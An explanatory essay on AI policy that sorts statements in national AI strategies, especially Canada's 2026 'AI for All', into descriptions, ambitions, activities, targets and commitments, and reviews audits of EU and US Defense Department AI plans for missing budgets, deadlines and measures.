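# Why official AI strategies describe current activity instead of making binding commitments

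## What national AI strategies and safety frameworks are, and what can make them binding

A national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy is an official document that sets out a government's aims for the technology and how it plans to achieve them. Canada published what most researchers regard as the first in 2017, and 95 countries had one by the end of 2025. A typical strategy covers research, skills, the use of AI in public services and some ethical principles. Because a strategy is not a law, whether it obliges anyone to act depends on whether it makes any commitments and whether they are backed by something such as a statute or a budget.

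### The documents, their authors and their readers

Researchers define national AI strategies differently. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted any document that was strictly about AI and covered a whole country. This included documents with titles like "policy framework" but excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, required that a government had officially adopted the strategy, but not that anyone had funded it.

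Ministries usually write national AI strategies. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) found that ministries of information technology, of economics or finance, and of education, science and innovation most often lead the work, generally after consulting expert groups. Companies and researchers read the strategies for signs of future funding and regulation, and foreign officials read them as models. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with few AI specialists draw heavily on the African Union's strategy when writing their own.

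Individual departments also write strategies for their own use of AI. In the United States, these strategies follow from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. In April 2025, OMB gave each large agency 180 days to publish an AI strategy on a standard template. Each agency had to list its most important current and planned uses of AI, assess how mature they were, and describe its plans for areas such as data, infrastructure and hiring. OMB wanted the public and industry to be able to read the strategies.

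An action plan accompanies or follows a strategy and lists the tasks for carrying it out. Its main readers are the officials assigned those tasks. Some governments call the strategy itself an "action plan," so a document's title is not a reliable way to tell the two apart.

A use-case inventory is a list of the AI systems an agency uses or plans to use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required federal agencies outside defence and intelligence to file one by December 22, 2025 and post the public part online by January 28, 2026. For each system, staff fill in a form that covers the problem it should solve, the stage it has reached and who built it. For twenty everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings or unlocking a phone by face recognition, an agency need only certify that it has them. The trade outlet Government Executive, in *Agencies report over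 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), put the total at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 105% more than the year before. The think tank Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), counted 41 agencies and growth of 69%. The two sources agree closely on the 2025 total, so the gap in growth comes from different counts for 2024. An inventory consists almost entirely of statements about what exists or is already happening, and an agency cannot break such statements by what it does later.

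The corporate counterpart to a national AI strategy is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Regulators, customers and outside researchers read it to learn what the company has promised to do if its models become dangerous.

### From one strategy to ninety-five

Canada's first AI strategy was essentially a funding programme. The government put $125 million into it through the 2017 budget, according to *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a summary by the responsible department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The money paid for research chairs and for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. China and Finland also published strategies in 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018.

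Faveri and Bhasin counted 49 countries with a national AI strategy at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025, with another 30 preparing one. The European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries have regional strategies. Totals depend on the definition used. Bradley and colleagues, for example, found just over 40 strategies in early 2021, including those of regional bodies. Most major economies have revised their first strategy or started to, giving more attention to computing power, control over data, and safety. Canada issued a new strategy in 2026.

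Bradley and colleagues did not treat funding as necessary for a document to count as a strategy. That was a reasonable reading of how governments used the word four years after Canada's strategy had begun with a budget line.

### Where binding force comes from

A commitment is a statement that a named actor will do something verifiable by a stated time. It is binding when a law, budget, order or penalty creates consequences for breaking it.

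Commitments are hardest to undo when they are written into statute. The Advancing American AI Act required agencies to inventory their AI systems. The Justice Department's *AI Inventory* instead attributed this duty to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The inventories continued after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. OMB decided to keep them, though it had little choice because only Congress can repeal the Act.

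An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend public money on a stated purpose. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) puts funding for the second phase of Canada's programme at $443.8 million for 2021 to 2031, including $208 million for CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the chairs, and $40 million for computing. Public spending is also subject to review, and ISED had to carry out the evaluation partly because of Canada's Financial Administration Act.

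An executive order directs the agencies under a president. Trump's order of December 2020 started the American inventories. A successor can cancel such an order, as happened to Biden's. OMB memoranda rank below executive orders but work in much the same way. The April 2025 memorandum replaced one from 2024, and OMB noted in it that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. An agency that ignores it has to answer to the White House, but a citizen would struggle to sue the agency over it.

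Procurement rules also affect companies, because a vendor that will not meet the government's conditions loses the sale. OMB urged agencies to buy American AI products and announced further guidance to align federal AI contracts with its recommendations.

A contract binds the parties who sign it. OMB advised agencies to include terms that stop vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. A court can enforce such a term in a signed contract, but the same sentence in a strategy would only express a wish. Canada uses contracts for most of its programme. ISED pays outside organisations under contribution agreements that set the terms of the funding.

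When none of these applies, only reputation can hold an organization to its commitments. Company safety frameworks began as voluntary policies that a company could drop if it was willing to face criticism. Governments also rely on reputation. An agency may exempt a high-impact AI system from OMB's minimum safeguards, but it must then publish a summary of the exemption and the reason for it. OMB also forbids agencies to leave a system out of the public inventory merely to avoid embarrassment, which suggests that the prospect of embarrassment affects what agencies do.

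A strategy that a cabinet has approved usually has no statute or appropriation behind it, for procedural reasons. In Canada, a department takes a new policy to ministers in a Memorandum to Cabinet. The Government of Canada's *Drafters Guide to Memoranda to Cabinet* states that departments use the memorandum to obtain policy authority, not money. Money comes through a separate budget process under the finance minister and the prime minister, and Parliament then has to approve it. According to the Library of Parliament, the memorandum does state what funding the proposal needs, so ministers know the cost when they agree, but their agreement does not provide the money. Changes to the law need a bill, which Parliament may reject. A cabinet can therefore approve and publish a strategy before Parliament has voted on any funding or legislation it needs.

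### Obligation, precision and delegation

Readers easily mistake precise wording for binding force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international agreements, separates the two. It proposes three dimensions for judging how far a rule has the character of law. Obligation means that the rule legally binds the actor. Precision means that the text defines unambiguously what the actor must, may or must not do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

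The table shows how five documents rate under this scheme. Abbott and colleagues rated the statute and the two international agreements. The ratings of the order and the strategy extend their tests to domestic documents.

| Document | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute capping a pollutant | High | High | High: courts and regulators |
| Executive order to agencies | High for agencies, little or none for the public | Varies | Moderate: OMB issues instructions and reviews reports |
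| Cabinet-approved AI strategy | Low | Varies | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |

The last two rows show that how precise a commitment is doesn't depend on whether it is binding. The Helsinki Final Act, an East–West agreement on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding, but it spelled out fairly exactly what the signatory states expected of one another. The Vienna convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its duties were so general that they required little in particular. Governments added exact rules two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. National policies can differ in the same way. A strategy that announces 1,000 scholarships by a fixed date is precise but doesn't oblige anyone to provide them, while a statute that instructs a minister to "promote" AI is binding but could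 be satisfied by almost anything.

Drafters can also soften a duty inside a binding text. Abbott and colleagues list conditions, escape clauses, and verbs such as "endeavor" as the usual devices. American AI policy uses both conditions and escape clauses. Agencies must release their AI code to the public, but only "where practicable", and the waiver for high-impact systems is an escape clause, though agencies must give reasons for using it.

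Lawyers use the term soft law for official norms that lack full legal force, precision or an enforcing body. Abbott and colleagues do not consider harder law generally better, since parties who disagree may accept a weak agreement where they would refuse a strong one. They also note that non-binding declarations can shape expectations and lead to firmer rules later, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. A government could defend a loose AI strategy on the same grounds if the strategy contains some norm for others to build on.

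### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. If a rule counted as law only when people obeyed it, nobody could ask whether making it law changes what they do. Complaints that an AI strategy "is not working" call for a similar distinction, because they can refer to different failures.

Responsible bodies sometimes fail to carry out binding promises because of problems with capacity and enforcement that better wording would not have solved. OMB requires agencies to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for AI systems that form the main basis of important decisions, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information. Canada's computing project had money and agreements in place but ran one to two years late on key steps. ISED attributed the delays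 mainly to slow procurement, the number of parties involved and a shortage of equipment.

In other cases the promise is clear but has little or no force. Under Biden's 2023 order, a federal task force planned 500 AI-related hires between September 2024 and September 2025. This was a commitment in the ordinary sense, with a number, a deadline and a body responsible for meeting it. But the next president revoked the order about four months into the period, and federal hiring then fell. The change of course was easy to see, but with the order revoked, the government had no legal duty to meet the target.

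The most basic failure is a text that promises nothing. Faveri and Bhasin, who sorted the contents of national strategies, cited several passages as evidence of Spain's support for AI research and skills. One stated that "several universities in Spain have created new courses" in the subject. That sentence does not condemn the whole strategy, and it may well be useful to a reader who wants to know what Spain has, but it reports something universities had already done. Because it commits the government to nothing, a budget could not strengthen it and an auditor could not find a breach. A shortage of equipment can explain a late computer, and a change of president can explain an abandoned hiring plan, but neither explains why officials would fill a strategy with sentences of this kind.

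## How to tell a commitment from a description: Canada's 2026 AI strategy

A sentence about courses that universities have already created is easy to recognise as a description. Most sentences in a strategy are harder to classify, because officials write many of them in the language of action. Canada's latest strategy, "AI for All", is good for practice because it contains large sums of money and dated targets, but also many sentences that commit nobody to anything.

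### Six questions and five categories

A reader can test any sentence by asking six questions about it:

1. Who acts? A department can answer for a failure more easily than "Canada" can.
2. What will exist afterwards that does not exist now? It might be a law, a building, a published rule or a group of trained people.
3. How much of it will there be?
4. By when?
5. With what money, and is the money new?
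6. Who checks, and what can they do if nothing has happened?

The first four questions determine whether the sentence is a commitment, and the last two help determine whether it is binding. A quicker check is to ask whether, if the government did nothing further, an outsider could ever prove that it had failed to do what the sentence says.

Sentences fall into five categories, depending on the answers. A description reports what exists or is happening. An ambition expresses a wish for the future, with no measure or date. An activity with no defined result says that someone will "support", "explore" or "work on" something, which almost any amount of effort would satisfy. A target gives a measurable result and a date, whether or not anyone is responsible for reaching it. A full commitment has a named actor, a checkable result and a date.

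Many sentences include an actor and a result but no date. These are worth marking separately as undated promises. A government can postpone an undated promise forever without breaking it, but adding a year would make it a full commitment.

### Where "AI for All" came from

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled "AI for All", on June 4, 2026. Ha (2026) reported in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that it came "after months of delay". According to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government had held a 30-day consultation, the "AI Sprint", in late 2025 and published a summary of what it heard in February 2026. The law firm Torys, in *AI for All* (2026), put the number of submissions at over 11,000. A task force of 28 experts also advised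 the government.

The strategy has six "pillars": protection from harm, skills, adoption by businesses and government, computing infrastructure, the growth of Canadian AI companies, and international partnerships. Within each pillar, bulleted lists headed "Key actions" follow pages of explanation and success stories. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a shorter summary for the public, calls these "detailed actions".

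### Ten statements put to the test

The table applies the test to ten statements from across the document. "Canada will" counts as naming the federal government wherever the government could take the action itself, which is a generous reading. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

| Statement, in brief | What is definite | What is missing | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cardiologist and a soil-mapping firm are using AI with good results | Present facts | Any future act | Description |
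| Canada is investing $50 million over five years, through Budget 2025, in its Job Bank | Actor, sum, period | Anything new | Description |
| Canada will protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation | Actor | Result, date, money | Ambition |
| Canada will "work on AI transparency" | Actor | Result, date, money | Activity |
| The Department of Finance will "explore mechanisms" for reinvestment by Budget 2026 | Actor, date | Result | Activity |
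| Canada will invest $50 million in the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Actor, sum, recipient | Date | Undated promise |
| Canada will raise the number of CIFAR AI research chairs from 130 to nearly 200 | Actor, number | Date, money | Undated promise |
| 60% of businesses will have adopted AI by 2034 | Number, date | Responsible actor | Target |
| Canada will help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 | Date, maximum | Minimum, responsible actor | Target, in form only |
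| Canada will build a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031 | Actor, result, date | Size, cost | Full commitment, barely |

The minister's opening message begins with Robert Chen, a Halifax cardiologist who built an AI application that diagnoses heart murmurs in newborns, and Croptimistic, a Saskatoon firm whose soil maps help farmers use less fertiliser. Croptimistic also appears later in a longer story about a family grain farm. The stories make a reasonable case that Canadian AI is useful. But they describe work that Chen and Croptimistic did, and they would still be true if the government cancelled every programme in the strategy.

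Some descriptions are necessary. The government reports that only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Without a starting figure like that, nobody could measure progress towards 60%.

Even so, the starting figure and the target may not measure the same thing. The 12% covers businesses that use AI in producing what they sell, while the target covers businesses that "have adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have experimented with generative AI. If that counts as adoption, Canada is most of the way to the target, but if only use in producing what businesses sell counts, it needs a fivefold increase in nine years.

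The jobs figure has a simpler flaw. "Up to 250,000" sets a maximum, so one new job would satisfy it. In the chapter on skills, the government projects "over 250,000" jobs, which makes the same number a minimum.

The sentence on the AI Safety Institute is much more valuable than the one on transparency, which appears next to it in the same list. The transparency sentence mentions watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it. The government does not say whether it will require watermarks, fund research on them or only discuss them, and any of these would count as "work". The public accounts will show whether the Institute receives its $50 million. However, the sentence does not say how many years the funding covers, and $50 million spread over ten years would pay for a much smaller expansion than the same sum spent in two.

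One of the ten tasks was for Finance Department officials to "work with experts to explore mechanisms" that would encourage people to reinvest their gains from successful technology companies in new Canadian AI startups. Unlike almost everything else in the strategy, this task has an owner and a deadline, but the department could have met the deadline by holding a few meetings and rejecting every mechanism it looked at.

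The supercomputer comes closest to a full commitment, but readers have to combine two passages to see it. The promise to build the machine is in the key action under the computing infrastructure pillar, while the date appears only in a list of expected outcomes before the first pillar. "World-leading" is a loose standard and the strategy gives no price, but anyone will be able to check in 2031 whether the machine exists.

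Several of the larger sums come from the previous year's budget. Besides the money for Job Bank, the federal job-search service, the key actions include $1.75 billion for venture capital and $159 million to help firms protect their intellectual property. The government openly credits all three to Budget 2025, and the money would be there without the strategy. Another $500 million belongs to a lending programme at the Business Development Bank of Canada that the government says it will "utilize". The ten remaining sums add up to $2.36 billion, close to the total in BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*.

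Earlier announcements overlapped in the same way. Budget 2025 included $925.6 million for public AI computing, but $800 million of that came from funds set aside in the previous budget, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Budget 2025 also funded a Statistics Canada programme to measure the use and effects of AI. The 2026 strategy then listed that programme as part of a key action.

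### Counting the key actions

The next table counts every bullet under a "Key actions" heading. A sum means a stated amount of public money. A date means a year or event by which something should happen, so "over five years" does not qualify.

| Pillar | Key actions | With a sum | With a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protecting Canadians and democracy | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Skills, work and culture | 15 | 3 | 0 |
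| 3. Adoption | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 4. Computing, data and researchers | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Growing Canadian companies | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 6. International partnerships | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| *Partner-country list within Pillar 6* | *3* | *0* | *0* |
| Total | 60 | 14 | 2 |

One of the two dates applies to the Finance Department's exploration. The other is 2030, by which time prospective partners "have proposed" to provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity. This describes an offer still under negotiation. So none of the new key actions is a full commitment when read on its own.

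Pillar 1 includes only one sum of money, but five of its ten actions are undated promises with a recognisable result: a privacy law, online safety laws, the money for the AI Safety Institute, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, and renewed funding for work on AI standards. Four are activities, such as continuing a review of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal data. The tenth, a promise to protect elections, is an ambition.

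The partner-country list in Pillar 6 is much weaker. Its three bullets cover Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, and ten of their eleven sentences are in the present tense. For example, Germany "is Canada's anchor partner" and Saudi Arabia "is cooperating on tech and AI". Nine of the eleven have another country or an international partnership as their grammatical subject, and a Canadian strategy cannot direct either. The sentence on Australia and India points to a future agreement, since the three countries "are formalizing" a technology partnership. The rest mostly describe existing relations, but the heading "Key actions" makes them look like plans.

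Counting only key actions understates how many dates the strategy contains, because four of the eleven listed outcomes have one, including the targets for jobs and business adoption. But readers have to match the two lists themselves to work out which programme should deliver which outcome. The lack of named owners makes this harder. Of the 60 key actions, 51 begin with "Canada will", and only one names a department, Finance, as the one acting. Some others name a body that will deliver the work, such as the regional development agencies.

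### The critics and the government's defence

Reporters and opponents noticed the missing dates immediately. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) described a high-level document "light on timelines and details". Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that the opposition Conservatives and independent experts called it "very short on details". The count supports the complaint about timelines. The complaint about details fits some pillars better than others, since half of Pillar 5's actions come with a sum of money.

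Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, raised a different objection. She thought the government had taken it "on faith" that adoption would bring prosperity, as CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reported. Better drafting would not answer this objection, because a ministry can commit itself fully, with a date and a budget, to something that turns out not to help. But BetaKit quoted Ben Bergen, who heads the venture capital industry's association, welcoming the strategy's ambition.

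The government defends the looseness as deliberate. It presents the six pillars as permanent but says their implementation "must adapt as the world changes", and it promises to keep reviewing and updating the plan. It applies the same reasoning to its "missions", which are large projects on national problems. The first, on health, has $200 million, while the targets and order of later missions will depend on how the work goes.

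Part of this defence is sound. Canadian ministers approve a policy before they decide its funding, so a strategy published in June could not announce what a November budget would decide. Negotiations over data centres were also unfinished. But a government can adapt a plan that has dates by moving a date and explaining why. Without dates, outsiders cannot tell an adaptation from a delay. The government also promised to review the plan, but it set no date for the first review and assigned nobody to carry it out.

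### What the government has done since June

The government acted first on its privacy promise. On June 15, eleven days after the launch, AI minister Evan Solomon introduced Bill C-36 to replace the private-sector privacy law. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026). Officials must have nearly finished the bill when the strategy came out, yet they gave no date for it. Past failures may have made them cautious. This was the Liberals' third attempt to update the law (Karadeglija, *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*, 2026), and the previous government's general AI bill had also failed (Baker McKenzie, *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*).

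The government added an online harms bill to its agenda after the privacy bill, and neither had become law by mid-November. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026) reports that Budget 2026 includes $176.3 million over five years for a new commission to enforce them. The budget's *Chapter 5* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists "strengthening privacy protections" among the significant actions the government had "already taken". If this refers to Bill C-36, the government was counting a law that Parliament had not yet passed.

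The budget, published on November 5, also funded the plan to use more AI in government. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, reported $1 billion for adopting AI in departments and services, as the government cuts the public service by 10%. Osborne described the money as a fund for speeding up IT projects and found no further details of what it would buy. She also found $21.8 million for a fellowship to recruit technical experts, which appears to carry out another of the strategy's undated promises.

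The budget included a new promise to help Canadian AI companies gain access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign" computing capacity, using tools such as government guarantees. Osborne objected that the budget did not clearly define "sovereign". Without a clear definition, the government could count data centres that American companies control toward the 500 megawatts.

### Hard cases

The 60% target for AI adoption is easy to check, but no one is responsible for meeting it. Businesses decide whether to adopt AI, and they may do so because the tools get cheaper, whatever the government does. Ministers could therefore take credit for a success they did not cause, or blame businesses for a failure. The target still has some use, because Statistics Canada measures adoption and critics can cite the results. A fair assessment would also look at what the government controls, such as the $500 million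 it promised for regional programmes that help firms adopt AI.

The Finance Department's task poses the opposite problem, because its wording defined no result but a substantial measure followed. Budget 2026 contained the Canada Growth Incentive, described in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026). Investors who sell shares in one Canadian company can already defer the tax if they reinvest in another by the end of the next calendar year. The government proposed extending that period to up to five years in some cases. It also proposed exempting up to $15 million of an entrepreneur's gains from selling a business, and estimated that the tax breaks would cost $715 million over five years.

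The tax breaks closely match the subject of the Finance task, although they cover small businesses in general and not only AI startups. It is unclear whether the task led to them. McIntyre presents them as a response to executives and investors who wanted an equivalent to an American scheme, and who might have won one without any AI strategy. The test cannot predict such outcomes, only establish whether anyone could have shown that a promise was broken if the budget had contained no such measure.

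Vague duties are harder still to judge, because their force depends on who enforces them. The government "commits to" applying Gender-Based Analysis Plus, its method for assessing how policies affect different groups, "in a meaningful way". Nobody has the job of deciding what "meaningful" requires, so the word "commits" adds little. A "fundamental right to privacy" is no more precise, but under Bill C-36 a regulator would interpret the law, and a company that misjudged its duties could face a heavy fine. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the right would have low precision but high obligation and delegation. A reader who stopped after the first four questions would wrongly dismiss the privacy sentence as empty.

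Two sources report different maximum fines under Bill C-36, perhaps because they refer to different kinds of breach. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, gave $10 million or 3% of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gave $25 million or 5%. Companies would take either fine seriously, but Parliament Audit does not expect the law to take effect until about 2030.

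## How many AI strategies lack budgets, deadlines and measures

Nobody has counted the budgets, deadlines and measures in all 95 countries' AI strategies. Researchers and auditors have studied smaller groups of documents, and their results depend heavily on what they looked for. Nearly every strategy has goals, but far fewer have budgets. Fewer than half of European Union governments have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy, and none of nine US Defense Department strategies and plans fully described the resources it needed.

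### Agreement on aims, less on how to pursue them

In the widest of these studies, Faveri and Bhasin counted themes rather than commitments. They analysed 74 national strategies and three regional ones, counting a country's original strategy and its update separately. They left out documents that were not public and 11 that were not in English. They first read the documents to list their goals, approaches and principles. Then they reread each one and marked every item on the list as present or absent, copying out the passage that supported each decision.

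| Theme | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human dignity | Under 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Under 35 |
| Public consultation | Under 30 |
| Legislation and regulation | Under 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

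Almost every government endorses ethical AI, but fewer than 30 of the strategies focus on the laws and regulations that could enforce it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language but does little to act on it. These figures are consistent with ethics washing but don't prove it, because a government can regulate AI outside its strategy. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies in every member state regardless of its national strategy. Faveri and Bhasin similarly explain the low figure on national security by noting that many countries cover it in separate defence documents.

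The figure of 71 for research needs the same caution. Spain's strategy qualified partly because of a sentence about courses its universities had already created, and a funded research programme would have counted the same. The published results also don't include the number of strategies with a budget, a deadline or a responsible office. The study therefore shows which subjects governments think belong in an AI strategy, but not how many governments promised anything.

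Faveri and Bhasin conclude that regional strategies written at too high a level may have little influence. The Nordic-Baltic strategy, for example, consists mostly of shared values and shares only five goals and ten approaches with the region's national strategies. However, African Union members follow their regional strategy closely although it is not binding either, so abstraction is probably not the whole explanation.

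### Budgets and monitoring in the European Union

The evidence on funding is better for Europe. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI that encouraged every member state to write its own strategy, and it revised the plan in 2021. Two outside bodies have since reviewed the results.

*Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is based on a survey and interviews of national officials in 2024. Nearly all EU member states had an AI strategy by then, but fewer than half had a dedicated budget for it. The others paid for AI through individual ministries or specific programmes. In most countries the money was part of wider digital spending, so it was hard to tell how much went to AI.

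Monitoring was also patchy. The OECD found that some governments tracked their strategies with performance indicators, while others relied on general measures of digital progress. Few had commissioned an external evaluation or reported regularly to the public. These findings rest largely on officials' accounts of their own policies. The Commission also paid for the review, according to the OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*. Both are reasons to expect a flattering picture, so the criticisms are fairly credible.

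The other review, *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), came from the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money. The auditors surveyed the authorities that coordinate AI policy in the 27 member states. Twenty replied, and nine of those had set targets for public spending on AI over several years. That is close to the OECD's result, although a spending target is not the same as a budget. Because seven countries did not reply, the true number could be anything from nine to 16 out of 27.

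Some governments did put large sums in their strategies. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 and another €1.5 billion for 2022 to 2025. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019 to 2025 and added €2 billion in 2020.

The auditors mainly examined the Commission's own planning, and thought its plans covered the right topics when compared with American and British ones. The 2018 plan had 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for member states. But the only performance targets in either plan were for combined public and private investment, which was to total €20 billion from 2018 to 2020 and then reach €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission had no documented analysis to justify these figures. It had not specified how to measure them or agreed with member states how much each would contribute.

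Europe exceeded its AI investment target for 2018 to 2020, but the gap between American and European investment in AI more than doubled over the same period. Exceeding the target does not show that the plan worked. The auditors could not identify what member states had contributed, and companies and governments might have invested as much without any plan.

The Commission had more control over a narrower promise, to spend €1.5 billion from the EU research budget on AI in the same three years. It spent roughly that amount, but spending then fell below target in 2021 and 2022, when new funding programmes started late. Even for this spending, the Commission had set no targets for what the money should achieve. The auditors calculated that its AI grants had led to fewer patent applications per euro than the research programme as a whole.

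Member states had no binding obligations under the EU plan, and many missed its June 2019 deadline for national strategies. Ten countries had published one by then, five of them before the plan existed, and four still had none in mid-2023. The Commission had planned annual reviews but produced only one internal report, in 2022, which covered some of its own actions and none of its recommendations to member states. Even that incomplete report identified several delays, so regular reviews would probably have been worthwhile.

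The auditors also found a weakness in ethics, consistent with Faveri and Bhasin's figures. The Commission published ethical guidelines for AI, as it had planned, but they bound neither the member states nor the Commission's own management of EU funds. The auditors concluded that nobody could be sure the 2018 plan had made AI more trustworthy.

### The audit of the Defense Department's strategies

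The most detailed scores come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) assessed nine strategies and plans that the Defense Department issued in 2019 and 2020. Four applied to the whole department and covered AI governance, AI education, data and digital modernisation. Of the other five, the Navy wrote two, and the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps wrote one each.

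GAO looked for ten characteristics. Seven came from its earlier work on strategic plans, which drew on a 1993 law about government performance. The other three, on ethics, workforce and risk, came from federal standards for internal control, the rules for how agencies manage themselves.

| Characteristic | What GAO looked for | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The strategy's main purpose | 8 | 0 | 1 |
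| Problem, scope and method | The issues, what the strategy covers and how staff developed it | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Goals and objectives | The overall results wanted | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Activities, milestones and performance measures | Steps towards the goals and ways to gauge results | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resources and investments | Costs, and the sources and types of resources needed | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who manages and oversees the work, and how they coordinate | 7 | 1 | 1 |
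| External factors | Outside conditions that could affect the goals | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ethical values | A commitment to integrity and ethics | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce | A commitment to recruit, develop and keep competent staff | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk | Risks to the objectives and how to respond to them | 0 | 4 | 5 |

All nine documents stated their goals fully, but only one fully covered activities, milestones and measures. None fully described resources, and four did not describe them at all. The documents did well on elements a drafter can write without a decision from anyone else, such as a mission or a goal, but badly on those that needed an agreed budget or a frank account of what might go wrong.

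The score for roles is better than the Canadian strategy might suggest, but GAO set an easier standard there. A document could meet it by stating who would manage and oversee the strategy, without naming an owner for each task. The score for milestones is less precise than it looks because GAO put activities, milestones and measures in one category. "Partly" could mean a list of tasks with no dates or with dates for only some of them, so the audit does not show how many of the documents lacked deadlines altogether.

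GAO separately assessed the department's main AI strategy, a classified document from 2018, and scored it together with its public summary. The strategy fully met the tests for mission, goals, ethics and workforce and partly met the other six. It had milestones and measures for some activities and discussed resources in general terms, without identifying the staff, technology or contracts it would require.

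Officials gave GAO several explanations for the gaps. A member of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the unit then leading the department's work on AI, said nobody had determined the resources when the 2018 strategy came out. Marine Corps officials said their AI projects were too new for sensible milestones. An Army official said Army strategies do not usually include performance measures and that such details belong in an "execute order", the instruction that starts an operation.

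These are reasonable explanations for some omissions, but the department had also never told the drafters what to include. In September 2018 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the services to write annexes to the main strategy without specifying their contents. The Air Force followed the structure of the main strategy, which had no section on method, so its annex had none either.

### What the department has done since

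The Defense Department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, which also covered its inventory of AI projects and cooperation between its units. GAO now counts six of them as implemented. The department issued a new strategy in November 2023 and, in March 2024, guidance on carrying it out. Under the guidance, officials review every year whether the strategy needs updating. They also have a process for choosing performance indicators and checking whether those indicators remain useful.

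That is an improvement, but GAO's standard for closing a recommendation is lower than its standard for a complete strategy. On performance, it had asked for guidance that defined outcomes and included indicators for AI, but it accepted a strategy with "key outcomes" and a process for developing the indicators. Its explanation names no actual indicator. On the contents of future strategies, GAO was satisfied partly because the 2023 strategy includes four principles from GAO's accountability framework, which overlap with the ten characteristics. GAO did not score the new strategy against all ten in its notes, so they don't show whether the strategy describes resources any better than the old one did.

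GAO's recommendation that the department define the roles of the military services and other units in joint work on AI is still open. In September 2024 officials expected to publish a charter by October and a directive on roles after it. The charter appeared in November, but the directive did not follow. The department then moved its AI office to a different part of the organisation in August 2025 and had to revise the charter. In August 2026 officials estimated that they would finish by April 2027, five years after the audit.

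### Whether newer strategies are more specific

In June 2020 the Brookings Institution published *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, a review of 34 national plans that ran to more than 1,700 pages combined. The researchers called most of the plans "far more aspirational than practical". They found that the plans generally gave little or no detail on who would be responsible or what the deadlines were, and that they omitted performance measures.

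The review is a weak baseline for measuring progress because the researchers wrote "most" and "generally" without reporting how many plans failed each test. Much of their criticism that governments ignored "funding realities" concerned the effect of AI on public finances, such as the loss of income from speeding fines once cars drive themselves. The review is therefore not proof that the plans had no budgets, and the researchers mentioned the money behind Canada's first strategy.

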